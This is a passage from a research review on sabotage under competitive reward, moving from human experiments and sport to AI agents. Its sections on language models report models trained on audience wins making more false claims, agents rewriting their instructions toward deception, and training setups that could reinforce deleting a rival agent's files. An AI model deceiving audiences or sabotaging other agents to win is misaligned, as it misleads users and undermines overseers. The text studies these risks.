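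The students did all their stuffing before anyone reported anything, so false reports cannot have caused the fall in production. Carpenter and colleagues attribute it to students expecting false reports. Across all sessions, 88% of students expected an accurate count of their work, but only 60% did where rivals' reports affected the bonus. After controlling for this expectation, the researchers found that the drop in quality-adjusted output was no longer statistically significant. The explanation is plausible, but the survey can't establish it, because students stated their expectations only at the end of the session, when those who had done little may have found it convenient to blame their rivals.

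In the middle column, the supervisor alone decided the bonus, so a false report could not help the person who made it. Students still undervalued each other's work by almost one envelope, though the difference only just reaches a lenient standard of statistical significance. Under piece rates, they slightly overvalued it. The share of exactly correct counts fell from almost 80% under piece rates to under 60% in this contest. The researchers suspect an emotional, perhaps unconscious, response to competing.

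### Ranking without prize money

Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2014) removed the prize in *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*. They paid 585 students in Rennes and Lyon a flat wage of one euro per period to decode numbers into letters, over ten periods of up to two minutes each. The students worked in groups of three that changed after every period, and they could stop to read a magazine.

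Students who saw only their own results averaged 23.2 correct answers. When the screen also showed how they compared with the other two in their group, the average rose to 28.8, although the comparison still didn't affect their pay. Members of their later groups could also see how often each person had finished first and last.

In another treatment, students could pay to lower the others' scores after each period. Each point removed cost five cents, with a limit of 20 points per victim. Victims saw their reduced scores but did not learn who was responsible. Some students paid to remove points, although a student who cared only about money would never have done so.

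Sabotage did little direct damage, lowering the average score from 25.5 to 25.1 points per period. The loss of effort was about eight times as large, with students who could sabotage one another solving 3.3 fewer problems than students who only saw a ranking. They did no work in 8% of cases, compared with 0.6% with the ranking alone. Students who never sabotaged anyone also reduced their effort, which Charness and colleagues interpret as a loss of motivation from working in a hostile environment.

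Another group of students could pay the same price to inflate their own scores instead. They bought about twice as many points per person as the students who could lower a rival's score. This fits the theory of dilution, since with three contestants, taking a point off one rival is worth half as much as gaining a point. It fits equally well with students having scruples about sabotage, since inflating their own scores doesn't destroy anyone's work.

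Money is evidently not necessary for sabotage. It is less certain that the ranking caused the sabotage, because no treatment let students damage scores without seeing a ranking. In a money-burning experiment by Abbink and Sadrieh, which Charness and colleagues cite, up to 40% of participants destroyed others' earnings with no contest, especially when they could hide it. The envelope experiment partly fills this gap because it included a group without competition, in which students gave their peers small gifts instead of marking them down. The wish to come out ahead can therefore add to sabotage that spite would produce anyway. This matters for AI agents that see a leaderboard but receive no reward for their place on it, though evidence from people can't establish how such agents behave.

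### Who gets attacked

The envelope counts clearly support the prediction that stronger rivals attract more sabotage. When rivals' reports affected the bonus, students undercounted the work of those who had produced more than they had. On average, they reported a lead of four envelopes as a lead of three. They did not systematically miscount the work of people who had produced less. Vandegrift and Yavas (2010) also had people perform real work in *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments*. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that the better player in those two-person contests attracted more sabotage.

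In 2013, Gürtler and co-authors used multi-round, three-person contests to test whether people hold back early to avoid becoming targets of sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that contestants who led going into the final round were sabotaged more than the others, and that the prospect of sabotage reduced effort in earlier rounds. Early effort recovered when the organiser kept interim scores secret.

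Contestants may work less because they feel that effort is pointless if others will undo it, or because they fear that success will make them targets. When scores are secret, contestants can still sabotage each other but don't know whom to target. The recovery in early effort under secret scores therefore suggests that fear of becoming a target is at least part of the reason. The envelope and decoding experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

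### Restraint, words and relationships

Students in the envelope experiment rarely sabotaged rivals as much as they could have. Where rivals' reports counted towards the bonus, a student interested only in money would have done best to report that everyone else had produced nothing, and the pay rule had no penalty for doing so. Each of the 40 students in this treatment assessed seven others, but only nine of the 280 reports gave a count of zero. Carpenter and colleagues had expected students to be bolder about quality, which is a matter of opinion, than about a number that anyone could check. As predicted, students marked down the quality of equally productive rivals but did not systematically undercount their envelopes.

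Some students may have reported honestly because they doubted that lying would help. Each report made up only an eighth of a rival's assessment, and a student well behind the leader had little chance of winning anyway. But honest reporting won no money either, so self-interest alone doesn't explain why so many students were honest. Students who expected others to count their work accurately also reported others' work more accurately.

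Harbring and Irlenbusch tested whether wording alone can strengthen this restraint. In the main version of the experiment, workers chose "number A" and "number B". In another version, the instructions used the words employer, employees, work and sabotage, and average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 7.1 units. The drop was largest under equal pay, where sabotage fell from 5.7 to 2.3. Under unequal prizes it fell only from 11.0 to 9.9, a difference that could be due to chance.

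The name thus seems to have discouraged pointless harm more than profitable harm. The new instructions also changed the setting from an abstract game to a workplace, so the word "sabotage" may not account for all of the reduction. The journal article's abstract still attributes the reduction to the word.

Letting the group exchange messages had a larger effect. All four members, including the employer, could read every message, and sabotage fell to 4.4 units. Much of the drop came from employers and workers agreeing on high, equal wages in return for high output, a contract employers chose almost half the time. Under unequal prizes, sabotage was still lower with messages (8.2 units) than without. The benefit disappeared in the last round, when there was no future cooperation to protect. This suggests that workers had refrained from sabotage more to preserve a profitable arrangement than to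 follow a rule against harm.

When an employer doubled the total wage bill, workers put in about nine more units of effort but did not reduce their sabotage. Working harder returns the employer's generosity and improves a worker's chance of winning, while sabotaging less returns it but lowers that chance. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, workers sabotaged more when the employer had personally chosen low prizes than when the rules had fixed them. Resentment of the employer can therefore lead workers to harm each other.

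Relationships between rivals also matter. The French students were less inclined to sabotage people from their own school but more inclined to inflate their own scores against them, so familiarity seems to have changed how they competed without making them compete less.

Repeated encounters have mixed effects. Vandegrift and Yavas found that people chose sabotage less often when they faced the same opponent throughout than when they met new ones, but low-ability participants also performed worse with a fixed opponent. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that fear of retaliation can deter a first attack. However, in experiments by Bolle and co-authors (2014), victims could strike back and then face revenge themselves, and these exchanges could escalate to the worst possible outcome. Victims also can't retaliate unless they know who sabotaged them, and the decoding experiment deliberately hid this.

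### What fouls and surveys can measure

Chowdhury and Gürtler recount a story of sabotage at Microsoft, which graded employees against each other under its chief executive Steve Ballmer. An engineer there reported that colleagues "will openly sabotage other people's efforts", usually by subtly withholding information. Stories like this are easy to find and illustrate the problem, but they don't show how much sabotage the same employees would have committed under a different system.

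Better field evidence comes mainly from sport, where referees and officials record offences as they happen. The contestants are professionals competing for real rewards, and leagues sometimes change those rewards from one season to the next.

In 1995, Spanish football began awarding three league points for a win instead of two. A draw still earned one, so a team that let a lead slip into a draw now lost two points instead of one. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta compared league matches with the same teams' matches in another competition whose rewards had not changed, which helps rule out general trends in the game. In the league, teams fielded more attackers and more defenders, with fewer midfielders, and committed more fouls. As Carpenter and colleagues summarise the result, teams put more effort into both scoring and dirty play, and the number of goals did not change. The two kinds of effort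 cancelled out, as they nearly did in the laboratory.

Corral and co-authors (2010) studied sendings-off in the Spanish league in the seasons before and after the change. Teams that were ahead became more likely to have a player sent off, which may have been because their lead was now more valuable. Sendings-off were generally less likely when one team led by many goals, as the theory of rank-based reward predicts.

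Fouls are an imperfect proxy for sabotage. Some are accidents, such as mistimed tackles, and referees see only some offences and may judge them more strictly in one season than in another. Defenders are a worse proxy, because a defender who takes the ball cleanly lowers the other team's score by doing his job. Harbring and Irlenbusch add that field researchers cannot observe what a team gives up through effort and sabotage, or exactly what it stands to gain.

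Judo has let researchers study how sabotage responds to a change in the penalty rather than the prize. Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter (2012) measured sabotage by the penalties that judges give for illegally hindering an opponent's attack. A rule change let fighters commit one such act without penalty, and fighters committed more of them at the 2009 world championship than at the 2007 one. Lower-ranked fighters committed more of these acts and higher-ranked fighters suffered more of them, in line with the laboratory results on strong rivals. Men and women did not differ significantly. The increase is what one would expect when the penalty is reduced, but the comparison covers only two championships, so other changes between them could have contributed.

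In handicapped horse races, the better horses carry extra weight to make the competition closer. Using British data, Brown and Chowdhury (2014) found that the weights made the top-ranked horse less likely to win. They also found more incidents in these races in which a jockey bumped another horse, blocked its path or rode dangerously. This fits the theory that harming a rival is more worthwhile when it can change the order of finish. But evenly matched horses may also run closer together, which would produce more collisions even if no jockey intended any.

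Outside sport, researchers have mostly relied on surveys. Drago and Garvey (1998) surveyed Australian employees, who reported that their colleagues were less willing to help one another where promotion incentives were strong. The survey covers everyday behaviour in real workplaces, but refusing to help isn't the same as doing damage, and employees seeking promotion may simply be too busy with their own work. The answers are also opinions about colleagues on a sensitive subject, and a company's culture could influence both its pay system and its employees' willingness to help.

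Larger surveys don't necessarily solve the problem. Charness and colleagues cite a French employment ministry survey in which 17% of nearly 50,000 respondents had experienced unethical behaviour at work. That figure combines sabotage with other mistreatment, so it doesn't measure how much people sabotage colleagues to get ahead.

Company disclosures are a more promising source because, unlike a withheld file or a quiet word to the boss, they leave a dated public record. Researchers can compare share prices before and after an announcement. *Relative Performance Evaluation and Strategic Peer-Harming Disclosures* (Bloomfield, Heinle and Timmermans, 2024) examines this subject. If a chief executive's bonus depends on beating a group of similar firms, an announcement that lowers those firms' share prices can raise the bonus even if it does nothing for the executive's own company. The motive is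 still hard to establish, since an announcement may hurt a competitor because it contains accurate bad news about the whole industry.

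## What training and selection under competition produce

A developer can change the agents in a contest as well as its terms, whereas an experimenter studying people in a laboratory can change only the terms, because the participants arrive with their scruples and habits already formed. The developer can train an agent on its rewards, or copy the agents that score well and discard the others. Either process could in principle make harming rivals a habit, even in agents that began with no tendency towards it.

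### Learning to disable a rival

Two experiments at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed in 2017 that agents can learn to attack each other even when attacking earns no reward. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) put two agents in a small grid world called Gathering. An agent earned one point for each apple it collected, and each apple grew back after a set number of time steps. The agents could also fire a beam, and two hits put an agent out of the game for a while. A hit did not change either agent's score.

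The reward was therefore absolute (k = 0). Disabling the rival could raise an agent's reward only by leaving it more apples in the shared pool. But the agent couldn't collect apples while it was chasing and aiming.

Each agent was a small neural network that learned by trial and error. It estimated how much future reward each of eight actions would bring. At the start of training it always acted at random, but by the end it did so only about one time in ten and otherwise took the action with the highest estimate. After 40 million steps, the agents fired more often where apples grew back slowly and where a hit kept the rival out for longer. The agents did not become aggressive where apples were very plentiful, since one agent could not have collected them all.

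Leibo and colleagues also found that agents that gave more weight to later rewards were more aggressive, probably because an attacker collects its extra apples only after the rival has gone. Larger networks were more aggressive too, which the researchers attribute to hitting a moving rival being harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, two wolves earned more by catching prey together. Cooperation was the harder skill in that game, and larger networks cooperated more. A more capable learner can therefore learn forms of harm that are too difficult for a simpler one, but it is not necessarily more hostile.

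Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, made the apples a renewable resource that could collapse. An empty spot had a 10% chance per step of growing an apple with more than four other apples nearby, a 1% chance with one or two, and no chance with none. A patch the agents picked bare therefore stayed bare until the game restarted. The reward was again absolute. A hit from the beam removed an agent for 25 steps.

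A single agent in a small orchard learned to harvest sustainably, but groups did not, at least at first. Early in training, the agents in a group moved at random, apples were abundant and firing brought no benefit, so they learned not to fire. After about 900 rounds, they had become so good at picking that they stripped the orchard. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

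From about round 1,500 the harvest recovered because the agents began to fire the beam at each other again, not because they learned restraint. Apples were now scarce, so a hit let the attacker take apples that its victim would have picked. In time the agents fired even when apples were less scarce. With some of the pickers always out of the game, the orchard could regrow, and the total harvest slightly exceeded its original level. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents depleted the orchard much more.

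Attacks on rivals therefore protected the resource, though the agents fought more than was good for the group. Perolat and colleagues estimated that late in training the group would have collected the most if seven of its members had not fired, but each agent did better by firing, regardless of what the others did. In another version, only one of twelve agents had a beam. It drove the others out of one area, harvested there sustainably and collected more than they did, while they exhausted most of the remaining orchard. Walls made it easier to exclude rivals and made the harvest more unequal.

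Neither experiment changed the reward rule, so neither can show what effect relative reward would have had. The theory suggests that abundance would protect rivals less under relative reward. When there are enough apples for both, an agent under absolute reward gains nothing by removing a rival, but an agent under a pure difference reward still gains from every apple the rival would have collected.

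Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) later built *SocialJax*, a faster collection of such games, and used diagrams to check that individual and group interests conflict in each one. *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method in which agents learn to rate their neighbours. The ratings change the neighbours' rewards, so how an agent treats others affects its own reward.

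*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) examines an extreme form of rivalry, in which training rewards one agent only for lowering another's reward. In its example of a cooperative game, such an agent always picks the move that gives its partner a reward of minus one, whatever the partner does. The paper calls this "self-sabotage" because the move also goes against the agent's own interest in the game. This objective is harsher than the relative rewards in the formula for R, which still count the agent's own score, so an agent rewarded by the difference between two scores would not give up three points to lower its rival's score by two.

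### Training language models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over customers with sales pitches for real products, voters with campaign statements for real candidates, and social-media users with posts about real news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two competing messages, and twenty simulated people with different personalities chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the message that the majority preferred and discarded the other, which amounts to a rank-based reward with two contestants and one prize.

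In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of the messages. The table shows this variant's results on new items. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained model, minus 50 percentage points. The last two columns give the percentage of messages that another model, GPT-4o, flagged as containing false claims.

| Task and model | Gain (percentage points) | False claims before training | False claims after training |
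|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased in both models. The gains extended beyond simulated audiences to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product description in 56% of 925 comparisons.

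The results are less dramatic than the percentages in the paper's abstract. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

Deception doesn't always seem to explain the models' success with their audiences. Qwen's false sales claims increased with almost no gain in sales, and Llama won more social-media users while making fewer false claims. The main comparison is also between trained and untrained models. Including a model trained on randomly chosen messages would have separated the effect of competition from that of further training of any kind.

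The victims in this experiment were the audience. In one example, the trained model made up the detail that a watch had a silicone case, which could mislead a buyer but left the competing pitch unchanged. This is cheating in the terms used earlier, because the model misrepresented its own offer instead of damaging a rival's. The experiment supports the worry that training on rank can make rule-breaking more common, but the models had no opportunity to commit sabotage.

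Competitive training can also go together with greater accuracy. *RLRF* (2025) describes an agent trained on a ranking system's feedback to revise documents so that they rank higher in search results. It won more often than untrained agents, and in most rounds its documents stayed more faithful to the originals. Whether the two go together may depend largely on what the judge rewards and can detect. For example, a customer who sees only a sales pitch can't tell whether the watch case is silicone.

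### Changing the instructions instead of the model

An agent's behaviour also depends on its written instructions, which are much easier to change than the model. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite their own instructions. Two agents competed for a contract. Each knew its true abilities, costs and timetable, but the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only their public statements. After one contest, an agent reviewed what had happened and revised its instructions. An auditor, also GPT-4o, compared every statement with the facts.

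The researchers tested six models on 50 contracts. When the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, the agents won 2% to 10% of bids before the rewrite and 20% to 48% after it, depending on the model. The rewrite also increased deception, which was already common. Agents made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of contests before the rewrite and in 90% to 98% after it. The share of turns that contained a false claim rose more, for example from 52% to 68% for Qwen.

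Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges as an "evolutionarily stable" strategy. A single rewrite can't establish that, because stability depends on whether honest agents could later displace the deceptive ones. The modest rise in deception may not explain the large rise in wins, since the agents may also have become more persuasive in other ways.

Several of the agents given guidance to rewrite their instructions towards honesty won often. With this guidance, Gemini won every contract and made false claims in about 40% of its turns, compared with 82% without it. However, the auditor counted more than five false claims per contest with guidance and fewer than four without. Gemini had evidently concentrated its false claims in fewer turns, so its success is little evidence of how well real honesty would do.

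In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), twenty copies of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved arithmetic problems over 25 rounds, differing only in their instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt, and a new agent replaced it with a reworded copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors. The design ruled out deliberate strategy because the agents didn't know the payment rule, never learned how they had done and could not affect one another.

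In one market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500 units, so an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money. In a second market, errors carried no fine, but agents paid one unit for each token, a small piece of text that a model produces. A typical agent there used about 309 tokens in the first round and lost 209 units. At that rate, it would go bankrupt in the fifth round. In a third, neutral version, the researchers removed two agents at random each round to see how rewording alone changed the instructions.

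| Market | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Charging for text made the agents far less accurate, although the market put no price on accuracy. The model gets more sums right when it writes out its working, so selecting for short answers also favored wrong ones. Surviving instructions included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Accuracy rose in the neutral version, though not significantly in statistical terms, so rewording alone does not explain the drop.

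Schaffer's argument that selection can favour harming rivals does not apply to this market, because the agents could not affect one another. But the experiment shows that selection can spread behaviour that nobody priced and no agent chose. If agents that finish jobs quickly also tend to hold machines longer than they need them, an operator who keeps the fastest agents could select for hoarding in the same way. This is a conjecture because Pilgrim and colleagues tested only arithmetic.

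In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated how people might choose among AI agents that affect one another by sharing a resource. Each of 512 simulated users picked one of three language models and gave it either a selfish or a collective attitude. The model then wrote a strategy as a short computer program. After several games in randomly formed groups, each user looked at another user picked at random, and the more that other user had earned, the more likely the first was to copy their choices. The simulation ran for 2,000 generations.

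In one game, each agent could take a little or a lot from a renewable pool each round. In another, a fund doubled all contributions and divided them equally. In the third, a group avoided a disaster only if at least half its members contributed. The table shows where the populations ended up. Group welfare runs from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Users with a collective attitude, groups of 4 | Users with a collective attitude, groups of 64 | Group welfare, groups of 4 | Group welfare, groups of 64 |
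|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |
| Shared fund | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Disaster prevention | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |

Small groups did better partly because some, by chance, contained only agents with a collective attitude. These groups earned so much that other users copied them, even though selfish agents usually earned more than collective ones in mixed groups. Groups made up only of collective agents were much rarer at a group size of 64. The results varied with how strongly earnings influenced copying, but larger groups were still at greater risk of poor outcomes.

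Welfare depended on the model as well as the attitude. About 41% of users in the small pool groups ended up with a selfish version of Gemini, yet those groups still achieved 91% of the possible welfare. Gemini's selfish strategies were evidently restrained enough to preserve a pool shared by four.

The users in this simulation copied whatever had earned the most, without trying to outrank anyone. They usually compared themselves with people outside their own small group, so ruining their own pool gave them no advantage. The collapse in large groups is therefore better understood as the ordinary over-extraction that occurs under absolute reward.

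Selection among language models can also increase cooperation. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which agents repeatedly chose whether to donate to one another, and the better-earning half of each generation survived to advise the next. Cooperation grew among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not grow reliably with Gemini 1.5, and declined with GPT-4o. The experiment had no control without selection, so some of these changes may have come from the way each model rewrote the advice.

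### When training attempts share an environment

GRPO, the training method that scores a model's attempts at a task against their group average, might seem likely to reward sabotage. Suppose an act costs attempt A c points and costs one other attempt d points, in a group of G attempts. A's reward falls by c, and the group average falls by (c + d)/G. The difference between A's reward and the average therefore changes by

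(c + d)/G − c

This is positive only if

d/(G − 1) > c

The same condition holds for an agent that attacks one rival under a pure difference reward. Normally each attempt runs separately, so d is zero and no act of harm that lowers A's own reward can meet the condition. A's relative score still rises and falls with its own reward. GRPO alone therefore does not reward sabotage, even though it compares attempts with one another.

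If the attempts share an environment, d can be greater than zero. Suppose that in the earlier example, where four attempts earned rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the first attempt deletes a file that the fourth needs, without lowering its own reward, and the fourth fails. The rewards are now 1, 0, 0 and 0. The first attempt's advantage rises from 1 to about 1.7, while the fourth's falls from 1 to about −0.6. The update reinforces the deletion and makes the fourth attempt's actions less likely, even if they were competent.

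Sabotage can even create a training signal where there would have been none. If all four attempts would have succeeded but one breaks another, the three that still succeed each get an advantage of about 0.6, and the update reinforces the sabotage along with the honest work.

Copies of one model make all the attempts, so a habit that the update reinforces in one will soon appear in all of them and lower all their rewards. This damage won't show up in the advantages, because they always average zero. A developer would have to watch the raw rewards, much as Perolat and colleagues had to look at the whole orchard to see that the agents were collecting less as they became better pickers.

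When a task needs several agents in one environment, a developer can't separate them. The developer could instead run many copies of the environment and compare each attempt only with attempts in other copies. Harming the agents around it would then not help an agent in the comparison. Taking their machine time may still help, because that raises the agent's own score, as the agents in Gathering gained apples.

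### From a profitable act to a lasting habit

Even when harming rivals increases an agent's reward, training won't necessarily produce an agent that does it. The agent first has to try it. The 2017 agents fired the beam constantly, because it was one of only eight actions and they often acted at random. The orchard agents stopped firing, then started again hundreds of rounds later, when random shots began to increase their reward.

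A language model explores much less widely, since it mostly produces text that its earlier training made fairly likely. If a model would cancel a rival's job once in 10,000 attempts, a training run of 8,000 attempts has only about a 55% chance of including at least one example. Some models refuse such acts, which lowers the chance further. But a model can also infer from the rules that cancelling the job would increase its reward, and may then try it far more often than random exploration would.

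The act also has to succeed, and the benefit has to show up in the reward that training uses. Agents in Gathering that discounted later rewards heavily learned less aggression, although disabling a rival eventually brought them just as many apples. If an attack only slightly lowers one score among many, its effect on the reward may be too small to distinguish from random variation.

Penalties can cancel the incentive if they affect the reward. El and Zou's models were told to be truthful, but the training favoured whichever message won, whether or not it was true. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, a fine for errors produced accurate agents even though none of them knew about it. Sabotage, such as deleting a file, is harder to penalise than a wrong sum because someone first has to find out who did it.

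Changes that seem to result from competition may have begun elsewhere. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of language models at three stages: after initial training on text, after further training on example answers, and after final training to optimise for preferences or rewards. Copies of the same model played one another for 200 rounds. When the models could see up to 40 past rounds of a game where each agent drew on a shared pool, they took the smaller amount about 65% of the time at the first stage, 31% at the second and 23% at the third.

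Most of the decline thus came from learning to imitate example answers, before any optimisation for reward. The earliest versions also barely changed their behaviour when the payoffs changed, so some of their apparent restraint may have been a failure to pursue points at all. The later versions were better at following a prompt that asked them to maximise their long-run payoff.

Finally, a habit has to carry over to other settings before it counts as a disposition. Ying and colleagues took instructions that agents had rewritten after one contract and tested them on nine new contracts. Qwen won all nine with instructions that encouraged deception and 67% (equivalent to six) with instructions that encouraged honesty. But the difference is only three contracts, all nine tests were bidding contests, and the model itself had not changed.

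Stronger evidence of carry-over comes from training that involved no competition. Betley and colleagues (2025), whose work El and Zou summarise, trained models on narrow sets of unsafe examples, such as insecure computer code, and found that the models also behaved harmfully or deceptively on unrelated subjects. If training on sabotage had a similar effect, a model that learned to delete rivals' files during training might also act against users who weren't competing with it. El and Zou also cite Kaczér and colleagues (2025), who studied a possible remedy that keeps the trained model close to its original behaviour. It reduced the spread of harmful behaviour but made the models perform worse.

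## Whether language-model agents exhaust a shared resource

Researchers can tell a language-model agent how a resource regrows before it takes anything, whereas the apple pickers in DeepMind's orchard had to learn by trial and error that a patch picked bare does not grow back. Several groups have given already trained models this information and measured how long the resource lasted.

The agents in these experiments had absolute goals (k = 0), such as maximising their own income or keeping their own electricity running, so depletion here is not evidence about relative reward. The agents may have knowingly taken too much at others' expense, failed to foresee the effect on the stock, given too little weight to later rounds, or followed their instructions.

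### Five fishermen and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents, all running the same model, fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses a catch. The program removes all the catches at once and, if they add up to more fish than there are, distributes the fish at random. It then shows the agents who caught what, and they discuss the results in a group chat. The remaining stock then doubles, up to the 100-ton limit. A run lasts twelve months, but if the stock falls below five tons, it collapses and nobody can fish again.

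Each fisherman earns $1,000 per ton, and the instructions set him the goal of optimising "his income in the long run over many months". They do not specify a last month, in which an agent could clear the lake without losing any future catch.

If the lake holds h tons and the agents catch x in total, it will hold 2(h − x) next month, up to the limit. The stock doesn't shrink if x is at most h/2. A full lake can therefore supply 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent.

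If each agent takes 12 tons instead, the total is 60, so 40 tons remain and the next month starts with 80. If they each take 12 again, only 20 tons remain and the third month starts with 40. That is too little for them to take 60 again, and the lake collapses. Each agent ends up with about 32 tons, compared with 120 for taking 10 a month all year. If each takes 20 in the first month, the lake is empty immediately and each agent gets only those 20 tons.

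Emptying the lake is thus a poor plan even for five selfish agents. It is less clear whether one agent should take slightly too much. If one takes 15 tons while the others take 10 each, the next month starts with 90. If every agent then catches 8 tons that month, the lake recovers fully, and the offender has gained 5 tons and lost 2. If the group instead keeps the stock at 90, each agent can catch only 9 tons a month for the remaining eleven months, so the offender gains 5 tons but loses 11.

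An agent that expects the others to empty the lake also has a reason to take as much as it can. The first harvest comes before any discussion, so the other agents have no chance to reassure it that they will hold back.

### Which models preserved the stock

In two other versions, Piatti and colleagues replaced the lake with a pasture that sheep graze or a river that factories pollute, keeping the arithmetic the same. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the resource lasted all twelve months, with five runs per model in each setting.

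| Model | Lake | Pasture | River | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 20 | 40 | 53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60 | 80 | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Qwen-110B | 40 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-4 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| All other models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The highest survival rate was below 54%, according to the paper's abstract. This is GPT-4o's average over the three settings. In the lake setting, two models succeeded every time, but most of the others emptied the lake in the first month or two.

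Agents can preserve a shared resource and still manage it poorly. GPT-4o's agents preserved the lake partly by fishing too little, and each caught about 71 of a possible 120 tons. GPT-4-turbo's agents each caught about 109 tons.

These models are several generations old. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the lake experiment with eight of them, running each one three times. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo again lasted the full year, and the other six again failed. Among models new to the test, DeepSeek-V3 lasted all twelve months with almost the maximum catch, while GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month of every run. Two small Qwen2.5 models also failed.

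There are few results for later models. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested a similar pool game in which all agents had equal rights, and reports that GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini all preserved the pool for twelve rounds in each of five runs. But the group in that game earns most when nobody extracts anything, while an agent at the lake earns only by fishing, so GPT-4o-mini's success does not contradict its failure at the lake.

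*Theory of Scene* (2026) gives an example from GovSim in which all five agents take 10 tons in the first month without anyone proposing it. These agents used a reasoning method that made them first consider whether their roles overlapped and whether they were competing for the same resource. One example with this added help can't show how often a model would succeed without it.

### Greed or a failure to look ahead

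In GovSim, GPT-4-turbo preserved the lake in every run and the pasture in none. An agent had as much to gain from overuse in both, so greed alone doesn't easily explain the difference. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the lake is easier because an agent has to track only fish, while the pasture involves both sheep and grass.

They also gave each model four sets of 150 short problems. Models that were better at predicting how the resource would change, or at calculating the largest sustainable harvest, preserved it for longer. Survival time was most strongly related to scores on a test in which a model chose a harvest on its own. Those scores accounted for 92% of the variation, and no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time.

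The last test can't distinguish greed from miscalculation, because either could lead a model to choose too large a harvest. The calculation tests are better evidence of poor forecasting, but more capable models tend to do better at many things, so the correlation does not prove that better arithmetic prevented overfishing.

Piatti and colleagues provide more direct evidence from an experiment in which they added a sentence to each agent's memory stating how much each agent could take before the stock would shrink. They based the sentence on "universalization", the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. Across the three settings, it increased average survival by about four months. Claude 3 Haiku, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral had emptied the lake in the first month of every run, but with the added sentence they preserved it for a year every time.

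GPT-4o-mini changed just as completely in the 2025 reproduction. Without the sentence, the agents divided all the fish in the lake equally in the first month, receiving 20 tons each. When the sentence was included, each agent received the full 120 tons over the year.

The sentence didn't reward restraint or penalise excess. An agent that already understood the consequences and wanted the fish anyway would have had little reason to change, so these results favour poor forecasting over greed as an explanation. But the sentence also gave every agent the same number to aim for. Some models may have adopted it without understanding the reason, and others may have found it easier to trust that the other agents would hold back.

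How the task is described also affects the outcome. Curvo and colleagues replaced the lake with a shared house, where agents had to spend time removing rubbish before it made the house unlivable, and designed the arithmetic to match the lake's. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B, which had exhausted the lake in every run, always kept the house habitable. Some groups discussed taking turns, which they hadn't done when fishing.

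Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models try harder to avoid a loss than to secure a gain, or that they have learned from human writing that people customarily share chores. Either way, the same model can succeed or fail at nearly the same problem depending on the story used to present it, so it is hard to attribute the failures to a fixed level of greed or arithmetic skill.

### An energy reserve without discussion

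Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, tested agents that could not talk to each other or see what the others had taken. Four copies of one model each managed the electricity of a "prosumer", a user that also produces power. Each had a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) during the day and needed 10 kWh at night. Even if an agent stored all its surplus in its own battery, it was normally 2.75 kWh short, so the four together were 11 kWh short each night.

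An agent could cover the gap from a shared reserve or switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand. It had to buy expensive "fallback" power from the grid to cover any remaining shortage. Agents could also contribute their daytime surplus to the reserve. If they requested more than the reserve held, each agent received the same fraction of its request.

The reserve could hold 60 kWh and started with 30. Each day a renewable source added

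r × S × (1 − S/60)

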